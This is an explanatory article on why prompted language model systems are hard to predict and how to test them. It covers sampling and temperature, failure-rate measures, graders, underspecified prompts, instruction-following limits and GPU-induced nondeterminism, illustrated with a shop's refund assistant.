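# Predicting and testing the behaviour of prompted language model systems

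## What is a prompted language model system, and what would it mean to predict one?

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. Most businesses use an existing model rather than train a new one for each job. They write instructions for it in ordinary language and surround it with software that passes it messages and acts on its output. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it answers. A *prompted system* consists of the model, its prompt, its settings and the surrounding software.

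Suppose a shop uses such a system to answer refund requests, with one firm rule that the assistant must never promise money the shop cannot pay. Breaking a rule like this can cost a company money. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, treated the chatbot like any other page of the company's website, held the airline responsible and awarded $650.88 in damages. Air Canada never explained what kind of program its chatbot was, so the case is evidence about liability, not about language models. But it shows why a shop would want to know what its refund assistant will tell people before putting it into use.

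### From a customer's message to a reply

A customer writes that the zip on a coat from order A173 has broken, and asks for a refund. The customer bought the coat six weeks ago for $120. After thirty days the shop refunds half the price, so the most it can pay is $60.

The model receives much more than this message. The developer has written a *system prompt*, standing instructions that go before every user message: be polite, look up the order before discussing money, never promise more than the payable amount. The developer has also supplied *tools*, ordinary functions that the model can call by writing a name and arguments in an agreed format. One looks up an order, one issues a refund and one hands the case to an employee. The *harness* is the software that feeds the model its input, runs its tool calls and keeps its history. It joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the conversation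 so far and the new message into one long text.

Another program cuts that text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score as a candidate to come next. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

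Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case that happens to be a refund request. Four candidates have the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the probabilities shift with the temperature:

| Candidate | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
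| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

(Each candidate counts as a single token here. A real vocabulary would split most of them into several.)

The next step is *sampling*. The software divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the candidates in proportion to their probabilities, draws a random number in that interval, and selects the candidate whose part contains it. At a temperature of 1, a draw of 0.50 selects "look up the order", while a draw of 0.70 selects the next candidate, which sends the case to an employee. At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and takes the most likely token. In both cases, the software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again based on the extended text. This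 repeats until the output is complete.

Suppose the output is a request to look up order A173. The harness recognises the format, queries the shop's database and gets back two figures, $120 paid and $60 payable. It adds them to the history and calls the model again on the longer text. In the usual design the model keeps nothing from the conversation between calls, so anything that is to affect the reply must be in the text the harness sends. This time the model outputs a message offering the customer $60. If an early draw had gone differently, the model might have skipped the lookup and offered the full $120 without any figure from the database.

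Since the reply depends on every part of this chain, testing the model alone makes little sense. Agents are systems in which a model calls tools over several steps, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, treats an agent's harness and model as a single thing to evaluate. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) goes further and counts any change of prompt, model or setting as creating a new system to test.

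In 2026, a Toronto car dealer's chatbot, "Quinn", offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car when the dealer meant to pay $20,000. The larger figure was what the customer still owed on his loan. The dealer withdrew the offer, then honoured it after a broadcaster called. The sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had caused the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the dealer's offer (Jalopnik, *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*, 2026). If that is right, the error was in the information the chatbot received, and testing the chatbot on correct figures would not have revealed it.

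### Behaviour as a probability distribution

If we hold everything fixed, from the model and its system prompt to the temperature and the shop's database, and send the message about the coat a thousand times, the replies will differ at any temperature above zero. Some will open with an apology, some will start with the $60, and a few may do something the developer never intended. The system therefore has a range of possible replies to this input, each with its own probability. Here, *behaviour* means the probability distribution over outputs for each input. The input is whatever changes from case to case, including the customer's message, any earlier conversation and the records that the tools return.

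The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as replies get longer. If a reply has twenty tokens and each has a 90 percent chance of being selected, that exact reply comes up about 12 percent of the time.

None of this requires anything mysterious inside the machine. Hydari and Iqbal point out that computers draw their "random" numbers from a deterministic algorithm. Fix the state of that algorithm, along with the model, the text and the computing conditions, and the same output comes back every time. The distribution describes what someone can know before the draw, which is the position of anybody trying to predict the system. (Deployed systems also vary for reasons other than sampling, some of which remain at temperature zero.)

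### Four things one might predict

"Can you predict what the assistant will do?" is several questions, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

The most literal kind of prediction is of the exact text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count, though nearly all of them are gibberish and very unlikely to appear. The shop doesn't need to predict the exact text, because "We can refund you $60" and "You'll get $60 back" count as the same event. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper proposing the prediction of AI systems as a research field, recommends that in such cases researchers predict "validity indicators", which are measurable outcomes such as success or safety, instead of full behaviour. After all, people often use these systems because they want text they could not have written down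 in advance.

So the shop will ask about a property of one output, namely whether the reply to this message will promise more than $60. Any single reply either does or does not, but the probability that it will can be anywhere from zero to one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of an input x, written p(x), as the probability that an output sampled for x shows the behaviour in question. If p(x) is 0.002 for the message about the coat, then "it will keep the rule" is a good prediction for any one run, but over a thousand runs it will be wrong about twice.

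Somebody has to define the property before anyone can predict it, and this takes more care than one might expect. When the customer in Toronto asked for $28,500, Quinn replied that the amount seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it. Two sensible people could disagree about whether that is a promise, and so get different failure rates from the same set of replies.

A failure rate is the average of p(x) over a population of inputs, such as all the refund requests the shop will receive in December, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. A forecaster can predict this rate accurately without knowing which customers will receive a bad promise, much as an insurer can price policies without knowing whose house will burn down. The rate is therefore easier to predict than the outcome for each message, provided someone has specified the population. The rate for ordinary December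 customers may not hold for people who have read online that the assistant is generous.

An average also doesn't show how failures are spread across inputs. Imagine two refund assistants with a failure rate of 1 percent. One promises too much on 1 percent of runs, whatever the customer writes. The other promises too much every time on one message in every 100, perhaps because the customer paid with a gift card, and never on the other 99. The second assistant is easier to repair. Jones and colleagues define a measure that differs between the two, the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at one half, it is zero for the first assistant and 1 percent for the second. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5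 percent. One does worse as the road gets more winding and another as the fog thickens, so a passenger who knows this can decide when not to travel. Two others fail in no simple pattern, which makes the same average much less useful.

The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of inputs, so even a rare failure can become likely. If runs on n inputs fail independently, each with probability p(x), that chance is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − p(x)). Jones and colleagues call this the *aggregate risk*. For example, an assistant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of overpromising in each conversation has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 conversations.

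But the shop's rule contained the word "never", so it concerns the worst case, which is the largest value of p(x) over every input anyone could send. This is a much stronger demand than a low failure rate, since one strange message that no customer has yet thought of is enough to violate it. It is also stronger than a limit on what Jones and colleagues call the *worst-query risk*, which is the largest elicitation probability among n inputs sampled from a stated population. Worst-query risk grows with n and is suited to forecasting, but the maximum over all possible inputs is not defined by a population, so no sample can represent it.

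A rule that the system will never write something is usually false if taken strictly. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every text has some chance of appearing, including a promise of a million dollars for a coat, unless the settings discard unlikely tokens before sampling. The developer can weaken the rule to a bound, such as less than one chance in a million on any input, or move it out of the prompt and into ordinary code. A refund tool that rejects any amount above what is payable enforces that limit whatever the model writes. However, it doesn't stop the model from promising more, and Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot wrote.

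### One input, one right output, one run

Programmers check ordinary software with unit tests. One function in the shop's code takes a price and a number of days and returns the amount payable. A unit test calls it with $120 and 42 days and passes only if the result is exactly $60. One run is enough, because the function will return the same amount for the same inputs unless somebody changes the code.

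The corresponding unit for a prompted system is the *test case*, which is one input with a stated criterion for a good output. (Anthropic also calls it a task.) For the message about the coat, the criterion might be that the reply promises no more than $60. Thousands of different replies would meet that criterion, so comparing the output with one expected string isn't enough. Instead, a *grader* judges whether the output passes. The grader can be code, a person or another language model, which is called a *model judge* in this role.

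Anthropic's illustrative refund test uses several graders. Code checks that the system verified the customer's identity, refunded at most $100, closed the ticket and finished within ten turns, while a model judge decides whether the replies showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Some of these checks use the *transcript*, the record of everything written and done, and others use the *outcome*, the final state of the shop's database. The refund assistant needs both kinds of check, because a grader that reads only the database will find nothing wrong if the assistant promises $120 and then pays out $60.

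One run of the system on one test case is a *trial*. A single trial shows only whether that run passed, so testers run several and need a rule for combining the verdicts. In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is correct. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish an *atomic oracle*, which judges one run, from an *aggregated oracle*, which judges a batch of runs. The right rule for combining verdicts depends on the requirement. They suggest that a politeness requirement could pass if most runs are polite, whereas a requirement to follow a fixed format should fail on a single violation. The rule about promises should also fail on a single violation.

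The choice of measure can greatly change how reliable a system appears. If a system passes a test case on 75 percent of trials, the chance that it passes three trials in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. The chance that it passes at least one of the three is about 98 percent. Anthropic recommends measuring the chance that every trial succeeds where customers expect consistent behaviour, and the chance that at least one succeeds for tools where users need only one success among several attempts.

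An *evaluation suite* is a collection of test cases with their graders, run as a whole. One for a support desk might cover refunds, cancellations and escalations to an employee. Repeated trials on one case estimate p(x) for that input. The pass rate of the whole suite estimates a failure rate for the population of inputs that its cases resemble. If the developer wrote all the cases quickly, they may resemble what the developer imagines customers send more than what customers actually send.

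## Why is a prompt harder to predict than a short program?

The shop's refund policy fits into five lines of Python, a common programming language:

```
def payable(price, days):
    if days <= 30:
        return price
    else:
        return price / 2
```

Someone who knows a little Python can work out a lot about these lines without running them. A $120 coat returned after 42 days gives a $60 refund. The reader can also make claims about all inputs at once. For any price of zero or more, the refund is between half the price and the full price, and all that matters about the number of days is whether it exceeds thirty. The reader can even spot a mistake. Nobody wrote a final deadline, so a customer who returns a coat after eight years still gets half the money back.

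Now take five lines of instructions for the refund assistant:

```
You answer refund requests for a clothes shop.
Be polite and keep your replies short.
Look up the order before you discuss money.
Never promise more than the payable amount.
If a customer is upset, offer something to make up for it.
```

A reader who predicts that the replies will be polite and concern refunds will almost certainly be right. But the reader can no longer establish claims that hold for all inputs. Suppose the owner of the coat is furious, and the assistant offers the $60 plus a $20 voucher. The fifth line encourages this, but the fourth may forbid it, depending on whether a voucher counts towards the amount. The reader may have an opinion about whether a mildly irritated customer, or one who only pretends to be upset, would get a voucher too, but cannot derive the answer from the five lines.

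### Specifications

The reader of `payable` also relied on Python's published definition, which specifies what `if`, `<=` and `/` do wherever they appear. Such a definition gives a language its *semantics*, an account of what each valid program means. The semantics is *formal* when it is stated with mathematical precision.

English instructions have no such definition. The blogger isaacvando writes in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't." The Java language specification is 892 pages long. If a Java program behaves differently from what the specification says, the Java tools have a bug that somebody can fix. If the refund assistant offers a voucher that the developer didn't want, there is no specification that anyone could use to show that the model malfunctioned.

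Prompts would be hard to predict even if models had no randomness. People often blame chance, however. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an article from a security company, attributes much of the difference between language models and compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine code) to determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. isaacvando has the better argument. A compiler that chose at random where in the processor to keep each value would produce different machine code every time, but every version would still do what the source code specifies. A model that gave exactly one reply to each message could still give a bad one, and somebody reading the prompt would be no better able to foresee it. Run-to-run variation is a nuisance for testers, but removing it would not give the prompt a semantics.

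Programming language specifications also have gaps. Trail of Bits describes a tiny C function that adds one to a whole number. If the number is already the largest that fits, C leaves the result undefined, so the program might wrap around, crash or do anything else. Three leading models translated the function into Python, where whole numbers have no upper limit, and none of them pointed out the difference. A C programmer can still look up which cases the language leaves undefined, whereas a prompt writer has no such specification to consult.

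isaacvando thinks someone could write a specification for prompts but doubts that it would help much. The stricter the language became, the more writing a prompt would resemble ordinary programming, and the developer would still need a separate tool to check that the model's output conformed.

### The part of the program that nobody wrote

A model computes its token scores from the text and from its *weights*, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while the five lines of refund instructions take up less than 300 bytes. The developer therefore can't read most of what determines the reply, because it is in the weights.

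Size alone doesn't explain why a prompt is harder to predict, though. The Python interpreter is also large, and the processor it runs on has billions of parts. The reader of `payable` could ignore both because the definition of Python summarises what they do. Nobody has a comparable summary of a model's weights, so the argument from size depends on the argument about specifications.

Keeping the prompts fixed and changing the model shows how much the weights contribute. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the May and August 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The August version was 48 percent less likely to produce text that is easy to skim and 14 percent less likely to mention customer support when the prompts left these points open. The prompts were the same for both versions, so studying them more closely would not have revealed these differences.

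In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, the AI researcher François Chollet starts from a 2013 discovery by researchers at Google, who represented words as lists of numbers and found that arithmetic on the lists could track meaning. Taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a result close to "queen". The same operation worked for other male nouns, so it behaved like a small program for turning a male noun into its female counterpart. Chollet suggests that language models contain millions of similar but far more complex operations, which he calls "vector programs", and that a prompt is an address in the space of these programs. In the request "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite in the style of" select a program, while Shakespeare's name and the poem are its inputs.

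On this picture, the refund prompt is more like the name of a function that somebody else wrote than like `payable`. The space is also continuous, so a slightly different prompt retrieves a nearby program that behaves slightly differently. A developer who tries one wording after another is searching nearby programs. Chollet calls this only a mental model and recommends keeping several. It helps explain why developers have to experiment, but it fits less well with cases where a trivial change of wording makes a large difference.

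### Requirements that nobody stated

The missing deadline in `payable` is an unstated requirement. The code makes it easy to see that the shop will keep paying half indefinitely, because Python adds nothing that the developer left out. When a developer leaves something out of a prompt, the model still has to produce a reply, so its training fills the gap. For example, the refund prompt has no instructions on whether to explain why the customer gets only half, or what to do if a customer threatens to sue, but the assistant will do something in both cases.

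Yang and colleagues call this *underspecification*, the omission of essential requirements so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. It is an ordinary feature of human language, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes from earlier work in linguistics. To measure its effects, Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the twenty requirements for its job and omitted the other ten. Python scripts and model judges then checked the outputs of three models against all twenty. (The judges agreed with people 95.6 percent of the time.)

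Models often met requirements that the prompt did not state. In 41.1 percent of cases, they met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. This share was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7 percent, and lowest for requirements that apply only under some condition, at 22.9 percent. For example, a travel assistant should warn about the weather only when it is a problem. Refund policies consist largely of such conditional requirements.

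These lucky guesses were also unreliable. When the rest of the prompt changed, the success rate on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as on a stated one. When the model changed to another version in the same family, the success rate fell by over twenty percentage points for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost double the share among stated ones. So a developer may find in testing that the assistant always explains the half refund, and have no reason to expect the same next month. The models in this experiment date from 2024. Newer ones may well fill more gaps correctly, which would make it easier to rely on behaviour that no one asked for.

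Developers aren't good at choosing which requirements to write down, either. When Yang and colleagues removed requirements from existing prompts, the models still met 65.2 percent of the removed requirements. Stating every requirement would avoid this choice, but long lists of instructions cause other problems.

### Lines without boundaries

Programming languages have *scope rules*, which determine where in a program a name applies. The variable `days` exists only inside `payable`, so a colleague who uses the same name in another function can't change anyone's refund by accident. A prompt has no such rules, and the model computes each token's score from all the text before it, so any line of the prompt can affect any part of the reply.

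An instruction in a prompt can affect seemingly unrelated parts of the task. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Mittal (2026) that combined school arithmetic problems with unrelated requirements about the form of the answer. For one model, one such requirement cut the share of correct answers from 93 to 27 percent. In a short program, a change to the page layout would be very unlikely to break the arithmetic.

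Developers try to use text to set boundaries within a prompt. The system prompt of a coding assistant described in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) has a pair of labelled tags around each section, to reduce the chance that the model applies an instruction from one section to another. Other developers rank instructions by authority. A prompt for model judges in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) ranks rules in five levels, from root rules that nobody can override to guidelines that context alone can override, and lets a later instruction replace an earlier one at the same level. The ranking is much like a scope rule, except that it is itself part of the prompt, and the model may apply it well or badly. Sometimes there is no ranking. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding tool, the model may follow either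 rule when a user's own rules conflict with a project's.

The position of a rule also affects whether a model follows it, but reading the prompt doesn't reveal how. In an experiment in *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), moving a rule to another place in a document without changing its wording raised compliance from 23 to 42 percent. Writing the rule in both places did worse than using the better place alone, whereas adding a second `return price` under the first in `payable` would change nothing. The whole effect came from one of the two models tested, as the other almost never followed the rule in any position. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models with lists of up to 160 rules, placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With all 160 rules, placement made a difference for four models, two of which did better with the rules in the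 system prompt and two with them in the user's message.

### Clashes or sheer numbers?

Models might fail to follow lines in a prompt because particular lines interfere with each other, or because there are many of them. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with between one and twelve requirements, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and checked the answers with ordinary code. On average, the models met a single requirement 71 percent of the time. With eight requirements, they met each one about 41 percent of the time and all eight in 5.7 percent of answers. The best model, GPT-5.5, first fell below a 50 percent chance of meeting every requirement when there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below it with three or fewer.

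If two lines of a prompt interfered with each other, answers that broke one should break the other unusually often. Vasileva found little sign of this, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of failures. Most of that correlation came from shared features of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences violates every requirement that involves counting sentences. Vasileva concludes that the collapse happens mainly because each extra requirement adds another, nearly independent chance to fail.

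In the pooled figures, 5.7 percent of answers met all eight requirements, whereas eight independent chances of 41 percent would give less than a tenth of one percent. Part of the gap comes from averaging over unequal models. If one model meets each requirement 70 percent of the time and another 10 percent, they average 40 percent per requirement but 2.9 percent for all eight. A more serious reservation is that Vasileva removed contradictory sets of requirements before testing. With twelve requirements, this meant rejecting about 98 percent of the combinations drawn. The result is therefore good evidence about compatible lines, but real system prompts aren't screened this way, and the last two lines of the refund prompt may already clash.

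In 2025, models seemed able to follow a few hundred instructions at once, at most. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68 percent of the 500, and the models tended to follow instructions early in the list more often than later ones.

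That figure is now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 post from a company that sells monitoring tools, repeated the test and found that current models included all 500 words. Arize then lengthened the list into the thousands to find where they failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99 percent of 5,000. On the longest lists, models also failed in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote almost no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a polite refusal.

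Including a given word is about the easiest instruction to follow, so Arize's result does not show that a system prompt can safely contain 2,000 rules. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included the word 98 percent of the time when that was the only instruction, but wrote the required number of sentences only 73 percent of the time. Vasileva found that word inclusion was among the few requirements met almost as often when others were added. Eliav tested a mixture of rules that included word counts, paragraph counts and exact openings, and none of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, gave a fully compliant response once there were 80 rules or more. Arize's and Eliav's results differ partly because Arize measured the share of rules met, while Eliav counted only responses that met every rule. A model that met each rule 99 percent of the time would meet 80 independent rules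 together in only 45 percent of responses.

Real instructions are longer and messier than any of these lists. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from working agent applications. They averaged 1,723 words and about twelve constraints each. Kutomanov reports that the best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30 percent of the instructions.

Kutomanov also describes a formula that predicts the share of fully compliant answers to within about 10 percent from the number of instructions alone. It was fitted to tests with up to ten instructions, and it does not predict which instruction will fail in a given reply.

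### Running the system

The reader of `payable` never had to run it, because two branches cover every possible input. A model offers no such division into cases. With 70 billion weights, each token takes something like 140 billion arithmetic operations, and no known method gives the reply to an arbitrary prompt more cheaply than carrying them out. (There are partial shortcuts for narrower questions, such as whether an answer is likely to be correct.)

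*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is *Turing complete*, meaning that one fixed Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can calculate any function that a program can, given the right prompt. For every such function φ, there is a prompt π such that the network, given π followed by any input x, eventually produces φ(x). In the proof, the prompt is a list of simple instructions for a machine with two tapes, such as move left, write a 1, jump to another instruction, or halt. The network carries out the instructions one at a time and writes down each step, so that it can always compute the state of the tapes from its own output.

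In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. For instance, no checker can tell whether any given program ever outputs a promise of more than $60. If one could, we could use it to find out whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. We would suppress the program's output and add a line at the end that outputs a promise of $1,000, so that the new program would output a promise of more than $60 exactly when the original finishes. But Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a program finishes for all programs. Since a prompt for Qiu and colleagues' network can contain any program, no checker can handle all prompts for that network either.

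This proves little about deployed assistants. Qiu and colleagues designed their network by hand and assumed exact arithmetic and no limit on text length. A deployed assistant has a maximum text length, so at temperature zero one could in principle settle any question about it by trying every possible message. In practice, there are far too many messages to try, even of just twenty tokens. A theorem about all prompts also doesn't establish whether any particular prompt, such as the shop's, is hard to analyse.

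Two other papers reached similar results with real models. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found a system prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal (Turing-complete) computer, one that can simulate any other. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same with a Llama 4 model and 1,857 rules. They also showed that untrained networks with random weights can do it, given a suitable encoding of the symbols. Since even a network that outputs gibberish can be universal, universality can hardly be what makes the refund assistant difficult to predict.

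And Rice's theorem is about programs in the first place, so it can't explain why prompts should be worse. Some very short programs defeat everybody:

```
def collatz(n):
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0: n = n // 2
        else: n = 3 * n + 1
    return "done"
```

This function repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. It takes 10 steps from 26 but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232. Computers have checked every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, and all of them reach 1, but nobody has proved that every positive whole number does. In September 2026, ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics developed by AI, presented a computer-checked proof that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, but it still listed the full question as open.

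So the claim that short code is easier to predict has to be limited to typical, self-contained code, such as the code people write to handle refunds correctly. Five lines of Python that call a language model are as hard to predict as the model. Still, a reader of `collatz` can be certain of each step and knows that the function will return "done" if it returns at all, whereas the refund prompt offers no such certainty.

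### Predicting what the developer meant

Prompts are easier to predict than programs in one respect. A shop manager who has never programmed can read the refund prompt and say roughly what the assistant will do, but could not do the same with `payable`. Developers train models on human writing and then to follow instructions, so a person's ordinary sense of what an instruction means is a good guide to the response. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, the models met them 98.7 percent of the time on average, so a prediction that the model would do as asked would nearly always have been right.

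One can predict the function from its text, whatever the programmer meant. If the programmer types `price * 2` instead of `price / 2`, the function pays $240 for the coat every time. Within limits, one can predict the assistant from what the developer meant, even when the prompt contains a mistake. If the developer misspells "payable", for example, the assistant will very probably behave as though the spelling were correct.

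Chollet would object to putting it this way. He warns against assuming that a model "gets it", and argues that if models really understood requests, replacing "rewrite" with "rephrase" wouldn't matter. That is a fair reason for caution, but a guide to behaviour can be useful without being exact. Vasileva's results suggest where this one becomes unreliable. Vasileva recorded whether each requirement was met and also scored how close the answer came. The models often came close but failed, as an answer of 48 words would if the task asked for 50, despite scoring about 0.96 for closeness. The requirements with the widest gap between closeness and success also tended to deteriorate fastest as more were added. A near miss does no harm when the instruction is about tone, but an offer of $62 on the coat breaks the shop's rule about money.

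## Why does the same prompt give different answers, and can that be stopped?

If a customer sends the message about the broken zip twice, the refund assistant may reply differently for any of three reasons. The software may draw different random numbers when it samples tokens. The hardware may round the model's scores differently because it is handling other people's requests at the same time. Or the company that runs the model may have changed something between the two messages. Developers can often switch off or control the sampling. Removing the rounding differences takes special software, and developers can prevent the provider's changes only by running the model themselves.

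### Sampling

As Hydari and Iqbal noted, the random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, so a developer can replay a run without turning off sampling by fixing the *seed*, the number that sets the algorithm's starting state. This works as long as the model computes exactly the same scores. Some providers offer a seed setting, but they usually promise only to try to reproduce the output.

The other option is to set the temperature to zero, which skips the draw. Not every model allows this. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Even at temperature zero, the replies can differ, because the scores are not always exactly the same.

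### From rounding to a different reply

Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The exact sum of 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 is 1,012, but a computer that keeps three digits and adds from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time it adds a 4. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds their sum, 1,008, to 1,010.

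Three digits is close to the precision used in practice. Models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps between two and three decimal digits, so it stores 1.00012 as exactly 1.

Graphics processors (GPUs) do these additions using small programs called *kernels*, which add in whatever order keeps the hardware busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that sums rows of four numbers on two processing units. If there is one row, the kernel splits it between the units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each from left to right. With the numbers above, the same row would add up to 1,010 on its own and 1,000 alongside three others.

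A server processes requests from many users together in a *batch* to use the GPU much more efficiently. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size depends on how busy the server is and can change during a reply. The customer's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though nothing they write enters the customer's conversation.

According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, the usual GPU kernels are repeatable but not *batch-invariant*, meaning that their result for one request can change with the size of the batch. The paper argues against the common explanation that answers differ because the GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results down to the last bit, but computing one row alone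 gave a different result from computing it with 2,047 others.

*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) found an exception on one type of Nvidia hardware, where repeating the same computation gave identical bits at only 30 percent of positions. The cause was one library's routine for attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the text. With that routine disabled, the results always matched.

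At temperature zero, a rounding difference affects the reply only if it changes which token is most probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) records a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one run, but gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent on another. The chosen word then becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the probability of every later token.

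In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two replies to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs diverged almost immediately. The comparison was token by token, so it doesn't show how often the meaning changed.

### How much the replies vary

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 replies gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

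Differences in a model's wording can also affect its test scores. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that varying only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school arithmetic problems, or 2.5 percent.

Yuan and colleagues found larger effects in *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They ran four models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of mathematics competition problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on average. For two models that did not write long chains of working, accuracy varied by less than two points.

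The test has only 30 problems, so nine points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by about one point. Individual answers still changed a great deal, but on a longer test the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Someone who compares two prompts on 30 test cases could easily mistake a change of GPU for an improvement. (How many runs it takes to avoid this is a question of statistics.)

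The models whose answers vary most don't necessarily have the noisiest arithmetic. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts 50 times in batches with other questions and recorded the token probabilities. The variation in these probabilities was similar across four models from different companies, four types of chip, and sizes from 270 million to 12 billion weights. It grew with batch size and depended heavily on how close the competing tokens' probabilities were.

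Under the softmax formula, the probability of one of two candidate tokens depends only on the gap between their scores. If rounding changes the gap by a small amount δ, the probability p changes by roughly p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.1, a token at 50 percent moves by 2.5 percentage points, while a token at 99 percent moves by only 0.1. A reply is therefore more likely to vary if it is long or contains many close choices. Fu and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate how likely a reply is to vary from the probabilities in a single run.

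Rounding also changes the probabilities at temperatures above zero, but at a temperature of 1 the random draw usually causes far more variation than a shift of a few percentage points in one token's probability.

### The price of repeatability

To make a kernel batch-invariant, a programmer has it add numbers in the same order at every batch size, which rules out some of the fastest methods. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 replies in 26 seconds with ordinary software. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

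Making one reply repeatable can also slow down replies for people who don't need repeatability. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang, a widely used program for running models, with eleven requests at once. In its ordinary mode, it produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven requests required a repeatable reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

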